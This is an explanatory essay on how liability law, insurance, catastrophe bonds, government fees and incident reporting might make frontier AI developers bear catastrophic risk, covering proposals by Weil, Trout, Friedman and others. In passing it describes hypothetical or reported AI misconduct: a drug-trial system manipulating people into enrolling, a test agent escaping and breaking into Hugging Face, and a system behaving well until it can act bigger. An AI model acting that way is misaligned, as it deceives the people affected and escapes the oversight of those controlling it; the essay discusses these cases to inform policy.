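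Smaller AI companies resemble anesthesiologists more than frontier developers do. A startup selling a medical chatbot may need insurance before a hospital will sign a contract, and it can't pay a $50 million claim from its own cash. There are also many such companies, and their losses are small and frequent enough for an insurer to compare. An insurer could reasonably demand testing, charge less for good results and expect the startup to comply.

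Hospitals' insurers could put indirect pressure on the frontier developers who supply the models. If insurers charged hospitals more for using one company's model than another's, the first company would lose sales, however much cash it had. Policies that cover only a declared model already give insurers a way to do this. The pressure would mostly be to fix faults that lead to customers' claims, such as wrong medical advice. A model could have an excellent record with hospitals and still help someone build a weapon, and insurers would not learn of that danger from the hospitals' claims.

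## Legal changes proposed to make liability and insurance work for AI

A legislature could try to create the conditions that liability and insurance need to work for frontier AI developers. It could make developers liable without proof of carelessness, require them to buy insurance, or order them to report accidents. Governments have done each of these in other industries. But most of the proposals require someone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

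| Proposal | Condition it would supply | Estimate it needs | Who would make the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A substitute for an agreed practice | The developer's own risk | The developer |
| Extra damages for near misses | A way to charge for harms too large to pay for | How easily a near miss could have become a catastrophe | Judge and jury |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer with a reason to enforce safety | Each developer's yearly risk | The insurer |
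| Nuclear-style liability | One clear defendant with insurance | Yearly risk, and the largest loss to cover | Insurers and the legislature |
| Shared liability for unpaid damages | Ability to pay | Each developer's risk compared with the others' | A regulator, using a formula |
| Catastrophe bonds | Someone willing to bear the loss | Yearly chance of a defined event | Investors |
| Government insurance | A way to charge for harms too large to pay for | Risk from each training run | A survey of experts |
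| Incident reporting | Data on accidents | None | Nobody |

### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and so hold developers strictly liable. He argues that the questions courts ask in negligence cases are too narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. In an AI case, it would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, but not whether the developer should have trained the model at all.

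Under strict liability, the victims' lawyers wouldn't need an expert to name the missing safeguard. The developer would have to decide which safeguards and delays were worth their cost, and it knows its models better than a court does. The victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

Strict liability would make the judgment-proof problem worse than it is under negligence, because a company would owe damages even if it had taken reasonable care.

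To deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost. Courts would award them when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a much larger one. He imagines an AI system running a drug trial that can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Their injuries are limited, but the system deceived people in a way neither its developer nor its user intended, and a more capable system might have done far worse.

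Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm, and 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe. If courts add $1 billion to the damages for each near miss, developers will on average pay $1 trillion per catastrophe, which is more than anyone could collect after the catastrophe itself. If only 10 near misses happen for every catastrophe, courts have to add $100 billion each time, and a developer with $20 billion can pay only a fifth of that. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that his proposal would probably fail with only 10 near misses per catastrophe. In that case, he says, governments might have to approve AI models in advance, as they do with drugs.

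After an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, a jury would have to estimate the chance that it could have become a $1 trillion catastrophe, and nobody knows the real figure. If the jury chose 1 in 1,000, the award would be $1 billion, and if it chose 1 in 100, the award would be $10 billion. Weil acknowledges the difficulty and wants safety researchers to develop methods for courts to use. A jury would at least have a failure to examine, with logs and witnesses, whereas an insurer has to set its price before anything has gone wrong. But a jury couldn't tell from the logs of a break-in at a software company how often similar agents would get into a power grid.

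Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a break-in cost its victim $5 million, a court might struggle to uphold more than about $45 million in punitive damages, far less than the $1 billion in the example. A law that fixed the amounts in advance might have a better chance because developers would know what to expect, but Congress can't override a constitutional limit.

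Trout also doubts that the awards would make models safer. If the awards were large and hard to predict, a developer might get more for its money by hiring good lawyers than by doing safety work. The most dangerous systems might also produce the fewest near misses because, as Weil himself says, a system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to do something bigger. And if the victim of a near miss settles or never sues, no jury considers what might have happened.

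### Compulsory insurance

The richest developers can ignore a demanding insurer because they don't need insurance. A law could change that by requiring them to buy it, but Trout argues that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If a law made many AI companies carry policies of about $100 million and let insurers exclude whatever they liked, insurers would charge too little, to win customers and gather data, and would exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would satisfy the law through their own captive insurers.

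He proposes an insurance requirement that covers fewer companies and much larger losses. It would apply only to the handful of frontier developers, and only to catastrophic risks named in the law. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy could not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or harm from the widespread use of AI agents.

The $2 billion in coverage is meant to give an insurer enough at stake to study the developer closely. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones. Two billion dollars wouldn't pay for most catastrophes, and Anthropic could easily pay that much itself.

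The premium would also be big enough for a discount to matter. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of this cover, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, and a 25% discount like the one in Kansas would save the developer $50 million. Anthropic could afford to forgo the discount, but $50 million would pay for a lot of testing.

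Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore says the government should encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association, in which insurers jointly cover a risk that none of them wants to cover alone, if they don't. A mutual would be cheaper because it returns its surplus to its members, and the developers could lend it engineers.

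Trout thinks an association would do less than a mutual to prevent losses. Anesthesia gives some reason for optimism about associations, because the Massachusetts insurer that cut premiums by a third for doctors who followed monitoring rules was a joint underwriting association. But the profession had already written most of those rules, and an AI association would have to develop its own rules.

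He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. A captive would tend to share its owner's optimism about the risks and wish to beat rivals. It has no outside customers, so it also has less reason to protect its financial rating by refusing a dangerous risk. And if the largest developers insured themselves, smaller ones might find no insurer willing to cover them, and the requirement would then force them out of the market.

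Even without captives, a strict requirement would stop every frontier developer from working if neither a mutual nor an association appeared. Trout considers this a bad outcome, though people who want AI development to pause might not.

Compulsory insurance also depends on liability. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that premiums will stop reflecting the risk if companies don't have to pay for the harm they cause. Insurers would also have no reason to prevent accidents that won't lead to claims.

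Trout prefers strict liability to negligence because it gives insurers more reason to fund safety research. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry wants every developer to meet the usual standard, because a developer that falls short may lose in court. But the insurer has less reason to fund research that would raise the standard, because more of its customers would then fall short. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for harm whether or not the developer met the standard, so it gains from anything that reduces harm.

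A compulsory insurer might also lobby for laws that limit developers' liability, since such laws would cut its losses. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby against such limits, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. But some of the richest companies in the world would own an AI mutual, so that period may be a poor guide to the mutual's influence.

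A mandate wouldn't make the risk easier to price. A mutual could still refuse to cover a developer that let hacking agents reach the public internet during a test. For less obvious precautions, the mandate would let the insurer demand safeguards but wouldn't help it work out which ones. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout agrees with skeptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff that many conditions would have to be met for this approach to work.

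### The nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying three features of nuclear law for what it calls critical AI occurrences, which are events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would be strict, fall only on the developer, and be capped. The developer would also have to carry insurance.

Naming one defendant would settle some of the hardest arguments about who is responsible. If the Southeast Asian medical chatbot in Tran's example caused a catastrophe, the victims would know to sue the American developer of the underlying model. Insurers could also offer one large policy instead of dividing their money among several companies that might be liable for the same accident.

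The firm that built the chatbot would then have less reason to be careful. Trout answers that as models act more independently, the developer becomes the party able to prevent harm at the lowest cost. This is convincing when an agent escapes from its developer's own test, but less convincing when a company connects a model to a chemical plant against the developer's advice.

American nuclear operators pay for accidents in two layers. Each site buys about $500 million of insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The second layer gives each operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

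Insurance also supports the nuclear industry's own inspectors. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practices. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but Anthropic wouldn't lose required insurance if it ignored the findings. The nuclear inspectors also work alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant, so their influence doesn't come only from insurance.

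Weil opposes the cap on liability. He thinks it makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, because a developer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. Trout replies that a developer's assets already limit what it can lose, so a $200 billion cap would not reduce the incentive of a developer with $20 billion. He also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make companies more careful, though it might make them do less business.

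The first part of this reply has weakened since 2024, because the richest developers now have more than $200 billion to lose. If Anthropic caused a $500 billion disaster, a $200 billion limit would let it keep money that victims could otherwise claim. A legislature could set a higher limit for richer companies, but insurance would then cover an even smaller share of that limit.

Weil's other objection is that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, while nobody can write rules that would make frontier AI safe. This matters more for insurance than the limit does, because nuclear insurers rely on that knowledge when they adjust premiums after an inspection. Copying their system would not give inspectors of AI companies the same knowledge.

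### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something like the nuclear industry's second layer. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman bases the proposal on the state funds through which insurance companies pay the claims of a failed insurer.

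Suppose a developer causes $300 billion of damage but can pay only $100 billion, and four other developers owe the remaining $200 billion. They split it in proportion to risk scores set by a regulator's formula. If their scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, they owe $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. The victims receive full compensation if all four can pay their shares.

Each developer would then have a reason to stop the others from doing dangerous work. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and safety practices and to share tools for controlling models. Rivals know better than most insurers where a frontier developer is likely to cut corners. Because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, he suggests Congress could write an exemption into the statute.

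A developer might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the developer that caused the harm spend everything it has before the others pay anything. Its incentive to be careful would then be about the same as now, because its losses are already limited to what it has.

He is not sure, though, that the law should always bankrupt the developer first. He considers exceptions for cases where the company might be close to an important safety discovery, or where a less careful competitor might buy its assets. Such exceptions seem risky, since almost any frontier developer could claim after an accident that its safety research was too valuable to lose.

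One advantage of the proposal over insurance is that nobody has to set a premium in advance. The regulator therefore needs to judge only how risky the developers are compared with one another, not whether a developer's yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%.

Friedman suggests basing the formula on computing power, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and revenue from AI products, which mostly measure size. A developer could reduce its share by training a smaller model, but not by testing a large one more carefully. Friedman compares the formula to the one American regulators use to charge banks for deposit insurance. Those regulators have seen thousands of banks fail and can check which warning signs preceded the failures, whereas a regulator of AI developers would have no failures of the relevant kind to study.

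Rivals, like the members of a mutual, would also find it hard to inspect one another's unreleased models. For example, other developers had no obvious way to see the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Friedman adds that the plan depends on courts finding developers liable. If courts rarely do, the other developers have little to fear.

### Catastrophe bonds

If insurers won't bear the risk, investors might do so through the catastrophe bonds proposed in the AI Frontiers article. Investors would risk money held by a separate legal entity in return for yearly payments from a developer. Regulators could require developers to have such bonds to get a license.

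The article estimates that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year. At the proposed rates, those payments would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. A $300 billion catastrophe would cost at least 600 times as much as the fund holds. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover less than 2% of that loss.

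The payments also give developers little incentive to be careful. A surcharge that doubled a careless developer's payment would cost it another $10 million a year, a negligible amount for a company of Anthropic's size.

The bonds also need a clear rule for when investors lose their money, and AI Frontiers describes three:

- The fund pays after a court awards damages. This is accurate but could take years.
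- The fund pays after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. This is fast, but the event may not be a catastrophe, and a real catastrophe may not include that event.
- The fund pays when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody then has to prove which developer was responsible, but a careful developer gains less from its care.

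Investors would set the bonds' price, so no official would have to estimate the risk. AI Frontiers argues that even a failed sale would be useful, because it would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they could not estimate the risk, or because they feared losing money on the bonds just as an AI disaster drove down their technology shares. The article suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against those shares. A price that reflected these concerns would be a poor measure of how careful a particular developer was.

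### The government as insurer

Private insurance and bonds can't cover a loss larger than the money behind them. In his paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes a government program that every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join. Developers would pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. If experts thought a run had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion.

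The fee works like a tax on risk, so it could influence developers even if the harm were too large for the government to compensate. This is its main advantage over ordinary insurance. Developers would also have to pay before a disaster, while they still have the money.

Earlier government programs charged fees that did little to encourage care. Trout notes that the nuclear program based its fee on a plant's maximum power output, so a careful operator paid the same as a careless one with a plant of the same capacity.

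He would base the AI fees on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which people give their own answer and predict what others will answer. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict on average that 20% of them will put a certain risk above 1%, but 35% do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus.

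The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% will therefore expect that view to be more common than the group predicts, and will expect to earn the most by reporting it. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. To address this, Trout proposes leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber the developers.

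The survey could encourage experts to give honest estimates, but those estimates could still be wrong. An oncologist can base a survival estimate on many earlier patients, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of this kind. If sincere estimates ranged from 0.01% to 1%, the fee for a possible loss of $1 trillion could be anything from $100 million to $10 billion. Combining the estimates into a figure in the middle wouldn't give anyone a good reason to believe it.

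Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage they cause, but reject a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. Courts can wait until harm has occurred and the facts are clearer. This is a good argument for ordinary damages but a weaker one for Weil's punitive damages, because a jury would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen.

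Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research. The government would add money to projects that several developers supported. He suggests a formula in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula rewards research that many developers find useful, but developers could abuse it by agreeing to back one another's projects, so the government would have to watch for such deals.

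This part of the plan doesn't depend much on setting the right fee, because even fees too low to change a developer's plans could pay for research.

### Reporting incidents

Schwarcz and Wolff would start by filling in the missing data, with a law requiring companies to report AI incidents and the safeguards they use. Insurers and governments could then see which failures recur and which precautions work. The law would only have to define an incident, so nobody would need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe first.

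They draw the lesson from cybersecurity. A 2022 law required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and the authors argue that such reporting could have started twenty years earlier. If it had, insurers would now know much more about which security measures work.

Anesthesia reviewers learned from both closed claims and critical-incident studies, but they had the advantage of knowing what they were looking for. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, lawsuits and insurers' filings. It found that misinformation dominated the incidents, while the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. An insurer could collect thousands of such reports and learn very little about biological weapons. A useful law would therefore require reports of the events that most resemble the feared catastrophe, such as agents escaping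 from a test or a safeguard failing when someone asks for help with a weapon.

Victims would not report some incidents because, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, they may not know that an attacker used an AI tool. The developer might find the attacker's conversation with the tool, but only if it searched its records.

Developers may also avoid looking for incidents if victims can use the reports in court. A legislature could keep the reports confidential but still let victims obtain the underlying logs. Insurers would need enough detail to compare cases, and the number of tests or users to calculate an incident rate. The state laws already require some incident reports, but developers send them to government agencies rather than insurers.

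A record of near misses could show that the same failure had happened at three companies and stopped at the one that changed its procedures, though even a complete record wouldn't show how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Anesthesiologists learned a lot from such evidence before they had reliable rates.

### Policy positions in late 2026

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, combined several of these ideas in September. He proposed four interventions:

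- an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency
- a working group at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate
- licensed organizations to verify AI systems
- a federal backstop, introduced in stages and modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, to cover losses too large for insurers

The database would help with the missing data, and the verifiers could make precautions easier to check. But Allen aims to help businesses adopt AI faster by making insurance available, which is a different goal from making frontier developers more careful. The role would also be new for state regulators, since most of their work on AI so far has concerned insurers' own use of it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

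Some industry officials have also called for the federal government to provide a liability backstop, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. If Congress promised to pay all damages above $10 billion and charged nothing for it, a developer that caused a $300 billion catastrophe would pay only a thirtieth of the cost, even if it could afford most of it. Such a backstop would recreate the judgment-proof problem for the companies that have become rich enough to escape much of it. Charging a fee based on risk could reduce this effect, but someone would have to estimate the risk.

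Members of Congress have proposed both widening and narrowing liability. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal law for harm from defective products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, but only if the developers publish certain technical information. Neither bill deals with damages too large for a developer to pay.

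Mondaq expected none of the competing proposals in Congress to advance soon. It also reported that some people in government and the AI industry oppose a liability shield because they think the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage their risks. Weil and Arnold make a similar argument against protecting companies merely for publishing documents and accepting outside checks, as the Illinois bill would.

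The November elections may have improved the chances of an incident-reporting law. Wiblin says in the podcast episode *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win majorities that large, though he is less sure of this than of support for protecting AI models from theft. Insurers would benefit only if Congress shared the reports with them.

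Anthropic's recent proposals focus more on preventing harm than on paying for it. In 2024, Weil recounts, the company told California lawmakers that it favored "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It wanted the law to hold developers responsible for catastrophes that happened partly because their safety plans fell short of best practices.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei called for much more enforcement before any harm occurs. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists five principles in Amodei's proposed legislation: risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of development. Regulators could block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. None of these principles is a liability rule or an insurance requirement, but a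 legislature could adopt them alongside either.

A regulator with these powers would share some of an insurer's problems, as Schwarcz and Wolff say of AI regulators generally. It would have to decide which safeguards to require and how much risk to accept, but it wouldn't have to price the risk. If a developer couldn't explain how it would contain a hacking agent during a test, the regulator could refuse to allow the test without calculating the probability of an escape.
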